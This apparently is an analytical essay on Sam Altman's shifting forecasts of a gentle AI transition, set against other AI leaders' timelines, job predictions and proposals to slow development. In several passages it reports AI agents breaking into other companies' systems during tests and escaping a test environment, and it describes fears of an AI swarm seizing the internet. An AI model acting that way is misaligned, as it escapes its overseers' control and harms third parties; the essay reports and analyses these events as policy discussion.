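Altman was warning about superhuman AI long before he predicted a gentle transition. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not assume it would arrive gradually. He thought nobody understood human intelligence well enough to say how far off superhuman AI was, so researchers might be on entirely the wrong track or "one algorithm away". In a second post, he argued that governments should regulate the technology's development.

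In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month he also wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically what the most powerful systems may do, but did not yet know how to arrange this. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year. They supported building superintelligence despite the dangers because they believed it would lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop it would itself be risky and difficult.

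The gentle forecasts of 2025 also contained warnings. *The Gentle Singularity* imagines AI doing ten years of research in a month, and the OpenAI post that expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" also called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic". Altman was open about the danger, but it is hard to see how he could expect both that danger and a gentle transition, especially in 2026, when his warnings became more frequent and more specific.

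### The streets before lockdown

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint of policy ideas for superintelligence. Altman discussed it that day with OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet and the company's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Altman said progress was still accelerating and "we believe we are very close now".

Then he told a story about the winter of 2020. (The transcript mixes up several speakers, but the context suggests this was Altman.) OpenAI's researchers were obsessed with COVID before most people were paying attention. They followed the numbers every day, planned to work from home and put copper on some door handles, and a journalist made fun of them. One cold night Altman put on a mask and walked around San Francisco for hours, expecting to be stuck at home soon. He looked through the windows of bars and restaurants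 and saw people breathing in each other's faces. He passed one other man in a mask, and they nodded at each other. Otherwise, "life felt totally normal".

Altman said he had not felt this so strongly again until now. He said that with AI "the change has already happened", but society has not taken it in.

This is a disturbing comparison for someone who predicts a gentle transition. San Francisco ordered its residents to stay at home about six weeks after that walk. The people in the restaurants were right that nothing had changed for them yet, but they could not infer from this what March would be like. *The Gentle Singularity* treats the calm of recent years as a sign that the coming years will be manageable. In the COVID story, the calm only meant that people had not yet felt the effects of something that had already begun.

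The pandemic also shows how a smooth curve can cause an abrupt change. Suppose a city has 10 COVID patients in hospital, the number doubles every three days, and the hospitals have room for 10,000. After 24 days there are 2,560 patients, and about three-quarters of the beds are still free. Six days later the hospitals are full. The growth rate never changed, but a government that had seen no reason to act in the fourth week would have to close the city in the fifth.

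People can often decide whether to use AI, which makes it different from a virus and helps Altman's case. People also adapted to the pandemic, and most of their old routines came back, though only after millions had died.

The rest of the discussion also mixed hopes with warnings. Altman hoped AI would make a decade's worth of scientific progress in a year, cure many diseases and let a child describe a video game and then play it. But he also said that "someone at some point is gonna use some model to develop a pathogen", and that the world would need ways to detect it and treat people quickly. He thought AI companies could not prevent this just by restricting their own models. Ecoffet suggested preparing measures that would start only if AI disrupted the economy, such as extra unemployment insurance or a 32-hour working week.

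OpenAI's official goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The panel expected this to disrupt the world in two ways, because a system that can do AI research can also do a lot of other mental work, and because it may speed up AI development.

Later that month, Altman set out the company's general position in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that widespread flourishing was "not guaranteed" and that a handful of companies might hold power through superintelligence. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further". He also expected AI's behaviour to become harder to predict as the technology advanced.

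TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compared these principles with *The Gentle Singularity* and judged that the language had softened, as if the takeoff announced in 2025 had not yet begun. That reads too much into the tone of a corporate statement. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had said OpenAI was very close.

### From July's optimism to September's caution

In late July, Altman said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and that he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". The episode came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. But he also called some of the futures that other companies describe "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them, according to ABC News.

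In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, disagreed that the singularity had arrived. He said that OpenAI's models had still been working on a task people gave them, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. In his view, a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez also objected that if the singularity begins while people are still in control and life seems normal, as in Altman's version, any new ability could count as a sign that it has started.

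On 6 September, two days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human help and that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

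The following week, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that people can control and monitor the model and that it will do what they intend. Requiring a safety case before training is demanding because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Altman had written in April that AI's behaviour would become harder to predict, so these arguments will probably get weaker as they become more important.

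He also told Fortune that he had had "almost a decade" to prepare for this, and that many more people had begun to grapple with it that week. This supports his warnings but weakens his forecast. He may find the transition manageable because he has been thinking about it for so long, but most people haven't.

In October Altman discussed AI's downsides with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he said one of his big disappointments with his field was that it had not explained well why AI's possible harms were worth it. People hear that AI might cure cancer one day, he said, and then they hear about a new industrial revolution: "maybe the last one wasn't that good and this one sounds worse". He said they imagine having no job and no control over their future. He presented these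 as other people's fears and did not blame them for being afraid.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later he and Brockman proposed a way to prevent it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should give people as much power over their lives as possible, and gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

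*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits based on a series of capability thresholds that AI companies would agree on. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

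Suppose the rule allowed AI to be twice as capable as people on some agreed scale. If people became 10% more capable, AI could too. If better safety methods then justified raising the limit from twice to three times, AI could become another 50% more capable. The rule might restrain AI very little if a person who uses AI counts as more capable, because every better model would then raise the limit on the next one.

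OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which Altman and Brockman called the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity can rank one model against another, but it is a poor way to compare models with people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, though they were far less capable than people in most other ways. Someone would therefore have to work out which abilities come with each score, and OpenAI's staff have often been wrong about what their newest models can do.

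Constantin also pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not. There may be little time to decide these things, because OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a perplexity score that its models could reach within months if they keep improving at their 2026 pace.

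In the proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, suggested sarcastically that Altman was in a position to act on his concerns. Altman and Brockman argued that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones. They said OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". The pause gives their words some weight, but it lasted less than two weeks.

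### In the singularity or on the eve of it

On 6 December Altman said on the a16z podcast that "we are on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said we were in it, and in June 2025 he had written that we were past the event horizon.

These statements are in the wrong order. AI did not get worse between July and December, when it helped to settle two of the most famous problems in mathematics. Altman may have used the word to mean two different things. In July he seems to have meant the period he and his colleagues used to joke about, in which AI rapidly gets better than people. In December he was talking about what AI might invent next and about full recursive self-improvement, which has not happened yet. But he did not define the word either time. Nobody can point to an event that would mark the change from "the eve of" to "in", so neither remark is much evidence of how far the transition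 has progressed.

Altman said his confidence that OpenAI could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He wanted limits on how fast and how far companies could take this, partly so that people could still understand AI and predict what it would do. Sanders reported that Altman wanted governments to impose the limits, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported that he wanted AI companies to agree on them. The words they both quote are consistent with either account.

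Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had reached this conclusion with regret. He did not think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". He also asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" and wondered what day-to-day life would be like, a question he had answered in *The Gentle Singularity*.

There are four plausible explanations for why OpenAI has both issued warnings and predicted a gentle transition. Altman might have been describing different periods, or contrasting AI's abilities with people's daily lives. He might have meant that the transition will be gentle only if certain conditions are met. Or he might have changed his mind.

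### A calm start and a dangerous finish

Altman's early forecasts make the most sense if they cover only the first part of the transition. At the DealBook Summit in 2024, he said AGI would matter less than people expected, but that many safety concerns applied to the later transition to superintelligence. *Three Observations* predicted little change only "in the short run". In November 2025, OpenAI applied the "normal technology" view only to AI "at around today's capability levels", and argued on that basis that most uses of such AI needed little new regulation.

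This reading reconciles what OpenAI said about superintelligence in 2026 with what it had said about chatbots, but it doesn't fit the best-known forecast. *The Gentle Singularity* expresses the hope that humanity will pass "uneventfully through superintelligence", and the anniversary post of December 2025 predicted that by 2035 OpenAI would almost certainly have built superintelligence and everyday life would have changed very little. Altman applied the gentle description to the same period that he and OpenAI had elsewhere called dangerous.

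The calm period may also be nearly over. In December 2026, an automated AI researcher was only fifteen months away on OpenAI's schedule, so a promise that life will stay normal until then would reassure few people.

### Fast-moving AI and slow-moving people

Altman may instead have meant that AI will change quickly while people's lives change slowly. This fits much of what OpenAI's leaders have said. In April Achiam said he thought AI was advancing over weeks and months, while most people checked on it about twice a year. He described people who try a chatbot, don't know about its more powerful settings and conclude that not much has changed. Altman said he had recently visited his first robot café and had expected to love it, but missed having a barista smile and ask about his day. If most people feel as he does, cafés may keep their staff long after robots can make the coffee.

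But Altman contradicted this reading in the same discussion when he said AI would have a "huge impact on the economy" and on how people live. Five months earlier, OpenAI had forecast that daily life would stay nearly constant. The COVID comparison also suggests a large change, because the calm it describes was about to end. Achiam also expected "some big change" once people realised what AI could already do.

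OpenAI's own staff show how quickly work can change when people use the newest models. Ecoffet said that over a few months, while the company was preparing its blueprint, many of its researchers went from writing most of their code to having AI write most of it. In October Altman recalled a day when Codex stopped working. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way", Altman replied, but the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't. These people are much keener on AI than most, so their experience is weak evidence of how soon other offices will change, but it does suggest that people's routines are less fixed than OpenAI's forecast implies.

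A more basic problem is that slow habits, which can delay the effects of a new product, can't protect anyone from a pathogen or from an AI system that people can no longer control. The transition could therefore be dangerous even if Altman is right about cafés.

### A forecast with conditions

The warnings fit the forecasts best if Altman means that the transition will be gentle provided people make it safe. His plan in *The Gentle Singularity* starts with solving the alignment problem. *Our principles* says the good outcome depends on decisions people make now. In September he made training depend on a safety case, and in November he and Brockman said they would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of it. OpenAI has also described itself as optimistic about AI but "clear-eyed about the risks".

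But Altman usually leaves out the conditions when he makes the forecast. He wrote that living through the singularity would probably feel manageable, without adding that researchers would have to solve alignment first. The anniversary post predicted both superintelligence and little change in everyday life, but did not say that the second depended on making superintelligence safe. In July, just after the breach, he expected the singularity to be "hugely positive", without making that conditional on companies agreeing on limits.

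This makes a large difference to what the forecast means. Suppose the chance of a gentle transition is 90% if companies agree on good limits and keep to them, but only 20% if they don't. If there is an even chance that they will, then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

so the overall chance of a gentle transition is only 55%. These numbers are invented, but someone who heard only that a gentle transition was 90% likely would be badly misled. Altman has never said how likely he thinks it is that the conditions will be met. His remark about recursive self-improvement in December suggests that he is not very confident of one of them.

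The conditions also change what people should do. Most people can get on with their lives if the transition will be gentle anyway, but if a gentle transition requires limits that no company has yet agreed to, somebody needs to secure that agreement. Altman said in April that people make better decisions when they have more time to debate them.

### A partial change of mind

Altman recognized the danger before 2026. He wrote about extinction in 2015 and signed a statement about it in 2023, the same year he and his colleagues suggested limiting how fast AI improves. In February 2023, OpenAI also warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption".

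Altman's attitude to stopping did change. In 2023 he and his co-authors justified building superintelligence partly on the grounds that preventing it would be risky and difficult. In December 2025 he was almost certain that OpenAI would build it within ten years. By November 2026 he was willing to say that never building it would be better than building it badly. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can expect to do something they would prefer not to do. But he described his support for limits as a conclusion he had reached reluctantly, and he had written in April that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learned more.

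He has also become less sure about how the transition will feel. In 2025 he wrote that it would probably be manageable. He has not withdrawn that forecast, but by December 2026 he could not say confidently what would happen in 2029 and was asking how people were supposed to live through it. He still expects the result to be wonderful, and on the same podcast he predicted that people would be far better off even if GDP fell because so many things had become cheap.

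## Where other AI leaders disagree

In January 2026, about six weeks after Altman predicted that everyday life would change very little by 2035, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (Amodei, 2026). He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought a competent security adviser would call this the most serious threat in a century.

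Amodei does agree with Altman that AI is improving steadily. Behind the headlines about breakthroughs and dead ends, he sees a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do, but he doesn't expect it to feel gentle.

Other prominent people in the industry disagree with one or both of them. In the table, a dash means no clear forecast.

| Who, and when | Capability | Work | Ordinary life | Slowing down |
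|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2026) | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners, possibly by 2027 or 2028 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go by 2030 | Turbulent | Yes, without stopping |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (2026) | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | – | Better health first, then vast change | Jointly, if necessary |
| Elon Musk, xAI (2025–2026) | Smarter than any person by 2027 | Optional in 10 to 20 years | Little need for money | Backed Amodei's September essay |
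| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI (2025–2026) | Human level at most professional tasks by August 2027 | Most office tasks automated by then | – | Only if a system might escape control |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft (2025) | – | Firms must first reorganise how they work | – | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2025) | Superintelligence "in sight" | AI should help people, not replace them | More time to create and socialise | – |
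| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2025–2026) | Gradual, with AGI already here | Every job changes | People get busier | Objects to alarm |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence (2025) | Human-like learning in 5 to 20 years | Strong effects | People will feel it strongly | Expected companies to grow more cautious |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla (2025) | AGI in about ten years | Gradual automation | Growth stays at about 2% a year | – |

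### How soon

Hassabis has brought his dates forward quickly. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October two to three. The far end of his range moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, so his estimates may not have shortened this steadily.

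His standard for AGI is high. The system must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915.

Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any person by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity put together by about 2031.

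Sutskever and Karpathy expected a longer wait. In November 2025, Sutskever called it "very confusing" that models did so well on hard tests while having so little economic effect. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared AI to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but has a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. On this view, companies had trained their models so heavily for tests that the results overstated what the models could do elsewhere. Sutskever later clarified that existing methods would keep improving models, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

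Karpathy and Sutskever both spoke before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result that is hard to attribute to practising for tests. In December 2025, two months after his forecast, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. But a year later, the economic effects that puzzled Sutskever were still small.

### How hard AI will hit work

Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026, he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% gap among young workers in exposed jobs, but this is much smaller than half, and its cause is uncertain. Amodei's forecast extends to 2030, so it could still prove right or wrong.

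He explains why he doesn't expect the usual recovery. When a machine does 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and may earn more. Farm jobs declined steeply only when machines could do almost everything. People then moved to factories, because a machine that harvests wheat can't run a production line.

Amodei doubts that workers displaced by AI will have similar jobs to move to. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require much the same general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one field would normally try another, but AI is improving at all three. It also seems to be overtaking weaker workers before stronger ones in each field. Retraining can teach new skills, but it is much less likely to change general ability. And when customers find a task that AI can't do, developers can collect examples of it and train the next model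 on them, often within months.

Economists often reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, it makes sense to leave people the work in which AI's lead is smallest, even if AI is better at everything. Amodei thinks this no longer holds if AI is thousands of times more productive. Suppose AI can do an hour's worth of a person's work for one cent, even where its lead is smallest. An employer would have no reason to pay the person more than a cent an hour, and just arranging the job would cost more.

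Altman expects calm mainly because organisations change slowly. Amodei accepts that some will take years to adopt AI, so his range extends to five years even though he expects AI to be capable of most jobs sooner. But he writes that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". Start-ups can help old companies adopt AI, or they can take those companies' customers. Staff at an insurance office might therefore keep their routines right up until it closes.

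Suleyman told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. Fortune turned this into the much stronger "all white-collar work" in a headline. If AI can do eight of a lawyer's ten usual tasks, she may handle more cases, or her firm may hire fewer lawyers. His forecast is consistent with either outcome.

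Musk went further in November 2025, saying that within 10 to 20 years work would be optional, like a hobby, and money would stop mattering. Huang, by contrast, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that some jobs would disappear while others appeared. Two months later he said he was afraid people would be busier because they would have more ideas to pursue.

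### Whether ordinary life will feel different

At the start of his interview with Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel said it was crazy "how normal the slow takeoff feels", even with about 1% of GDP going into AI. The remark is easy to misattribute to Sutskever, who replied that people get used to things quickly and that, to most of them, the investment was just a large number in the news.

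Patel then suggested that the average person would go on noticing little difference "even into the singularity". Sutskever replied, "No, I don't think so." His earlier remarks had been only about investment. He expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy and people to feel the effects "very strongly". The conversation supports Altman's account of the years up to 2025 but contradicts his forecast for the years after.

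Karpathy's view is closer to Altman's. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI would blend into the existing growth of about 2% a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find it, because each spread gradually and growth continued at the same rate. He expected the same of AI, which he saw as a continuation of computing. Patel objected that AGI would differ from earlier tools because it would itself be labour. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because it seemed to deny the premise that AGI had arrived. AGI as most people define it could replace a worker rather than just help one, as a phone does, and a company could make a million copies of it.

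Amodei thinks economic growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. Nadella told Patel in February 2025 that announcing AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. After ten years, an economy growing at 2% a year is 22% larger, one growing at 10% is 2.6 times as large, and one growing at 20% is more than six times as large. Growth of 20% would double output in under four years, which is about the pace that Christiano called a slow takeoff.

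Karpathy's examples show that life can change even if growth stays at 2%. The smartphone changed how people spend their evenings, meet partners and find their way home, but economists can hardly see its effect in GDP.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis expects AI's impact to be perhaps "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He had made the same comparison at Stanford in June, where he said people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (McDowell, 2026). If the Industrial Revolution took a century, this would literally mean ten times as much change in a decade, or a hundred times the pace. Even at a tenth of that pace, life would be hard to describe as mostly familiar. But Hassabis expects the change to begin pleasantly, with people first feeling AI's benefits in their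 health.

Zuckerberg described a much milder future in a July 2025 letter about what he calls personal superintelligence. He expected people to spend less time in office software and more time creating things and seeing each other. He also wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence empowered individuals or replaced large parts of society, so he was describing a future he wanted as well as one he expected.

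### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI down was more or less impossible, because dictatorships would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*). But he had also written that clearer evidence of danger might eventually justify much stronger action. By June, his company was suggesting a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

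In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

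Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, since nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 were capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk both backed the essay within a day. Even with a slowdown, Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast".

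On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to bring this about. They would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. They would also set limits on the pace of AI development, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

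### What 14 days would buy

During the waiting period, researchers still have the previous model. If AI's usefulness for research doubles every D days, and the company has to use a model that is w days older, then

relative usefulness = 2^(−w/D)

With a doubling time of 120 days, a 14-day wait makes the company's AI about 8% less useful than it would have been, and a 60-day wait makes it 29% less useful. If the doubling time falls to 30 days, the losses grow to 28% and 75%. The rule therefore has little effect when progress is slow and much more when it is fast. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

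A waiting period would also rule out the most extreme feedback. If each generation of AI has to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, however capable they are, while a 14-day wait hardly limits the pace because it allows 26.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, thought the offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would give humanity only 84 more days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow down to 50, when in his view the driver should stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

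Häggström's figure of 84 days is high because he assumed that research would stop during each wait. Two estimates that assume research continues with the older model are lower.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

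*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is the source for the first two columns of delays, where the lower row covers waits of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) is the source for the last column. Both used models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so neither independently confirms the other, and the uncertainty is large. Lifland assumed the rule would cover every small improvement, but a company could weaken it by releasing many minor updates and claiming that none was much more capable than the last.

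Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the waiting period, gaining one year would require a waiting period of about six months. Lifland thinks even a one-year delay would fall far short, because he expects it to take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China.

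Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. He argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, because talented recruits tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can do this only by racing towards superintelligence itself, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Häggström argues on moral grounds that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever anyone else does. His argument is persuasive if the danger is as great as he believes and rivals would take longer than Anthropic to reach superintelligence. If a more reckless company would take over the lead, it is much less clear that stopping alone would delay anything.

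### What the others would do

In July, Hassabis proposed that American AI companies let a new standards body examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the models in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if necessary.

This would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it wouldn't slow the feedback described in Amodei's proposal, since a company could use the model for its own research throughout the 30 days. It would also widen the gap between internal and public models.

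In October Hassabis said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The same month, according to Kanchwala, he warned that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (IT之家, 2026) reports that on 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in calling for AI governance. These positions are compatible if he wants rules that experts can revise every few months and fears laws that can't keep up.

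Suleyman said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Huang complained the following month that predictions of doom were discouraging the investment that would make AI safer.

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their AI began to feel powerful to them. Less than a year later, Amodei and Altman both called for limits, which is consistent with his forecast. Sutskever had planned to build superintelligence without releasing anything first, but by the time of the interview he put more weight on showing people AI in stages, because he thought they could not imagine it otherwise.

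### Why they disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about how to define AGI. Huang can say that AGI has arrived while Hassabis puts it two or three years away, even if both are looking at the same models. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than most and still expects it much sooner than Karpathy does.

Beliefs about feedback and diffusion explain more of the disagreement. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own development and that companies will adopt it faster than any earlier technology. Karpathy said the same feedback has been going on for decades, since programmers have always used computers to build better computers. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses how the outside world might hold AI back. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before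 its makers can correct it, which takes time, and people may not want to be the ones it fails on. In November 2025, Nadella said that growth would come only after firms had changed their workflows. Someone convinced by these arguments will expect a calm decade even if AI is superhuman in the laboratory.

They also measure disruption differently. Karpathy looks at GDP, Amodei at entry-level jobs and Altman at how life feels, so all three could be right about the same year. If half of new graduates couldn't find office work while the companies that would have hired them produced slightly more with AI, Amodei's predicted jobs crisis would have happened, but GDP growth might stay at 2% and life would feel normal to most people over 40.

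Trencseni (2025) observes in *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* that people's positions shape their views. Altman needs customers and investors who feel comfortable with rapid progress. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, and warnings about a product's power also advertise it. Hassabis runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, so he benefits if people expect medical breakthroughs first. Microsoft sells the software that Suleyman expects to automate offices and that Nadella wants firms to reorganise around. Zuckerberg's company earns more when people have free time to spend on its apps. Musk sells robots and has an AI company that could use a slowdown to catch up. Sutskever was raising money for a small laboratory when he said that research mattered more than scale, and Karpathy was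 building a school, which would be an odd investment if AGI were two years away. Huang sells the chips, and Mowshowitz reports that President Trump reinstated him as Nvidia's chief executive when the stock market plunged in November 2026.

Everyone in this debate has a stake in it, so it is more useful to look at what they are willing to give up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that month postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lifland estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

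## Reassurance and the demand for regulation

Slowing AI by much more than a few days would probably require laws, and legislators are more likely to pass laws that voters want. Some critics think forecasts like Altman's weaken public demand for such laws. They argue that when the head of an AI company says life will stay mostly normal, the public feels less urgency and puts less pressure on legislators, who then pass rules later or pass weaker ones.

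Every step of this argument could fail. People might never hear the forecast, or might not believe it. They might believe it and still want strict rules. Legislators might ignore public opinion, and lobbying or a change of government might delay rules regardless of the forecast.

### How critics read *The Gentle Singularity*

Mowshowitz makes the accusation most bluntly in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a passage-by-passage response to Altman's essay that objects to nearly all of it. He finds it hard not to read Altman's closing wish that we move uneventfully through superintelligence as "don't worry, nothing to see here", with the addition "so don't regulate me".

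The last phrase is Mowshowitz's own. Altman never asks for lighter regulation in his essay, and he writes that the sooner society starts discussing limits on how people use AI, the better. Mowshowitz complains that Altman then avoids that discussion. The journalist Matt Yglesias similarly wished Altman would name the new policies he thinks a richer world could afford. Mowshowitz suggests an honest Altman might reply that the world isn't that rich yet, and that anyone who names painful trade-offs early gets attacked for them. He considers this a strong argument. It would explain Altman's vagueness without assuming that he plans to avoid regulation.

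James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, also thinks Altman meant to persuade people. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he calls the essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative to mounting AI anxiety". Amodei had just warned of mass job losses, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis writes that if a company makes the future feel inevitable rather than threatening, "resistance dissolves". But he is sympathetic to the forecast, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity.

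Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the essay's central thesis as "AI is all upside" and mocks the idea that there are no real downsides because people get used to things. This is unfair, because the essay predicts the loss of whole classes of jobs. But if a technology journalist can come away with that impression, many other readers probably miss the essay's qualifications too.

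Campaigners for stricter rules explain in more detail than these critics how a calmer public would lead to weaker laws. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that elected officials respond to public demand, especially on issues that voters rank as important. When voters rank an issue low, officials and organised interests mostly decide it among themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues expected this to favour faster AI development in the United States in 2025, because the technology lobby was powerful and the Trump administration agreed with it. If they are right, anything that keeps AI low on people's list of worries helps AI companies, even if most people would support regulation when asked.

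### Altman before the Senate

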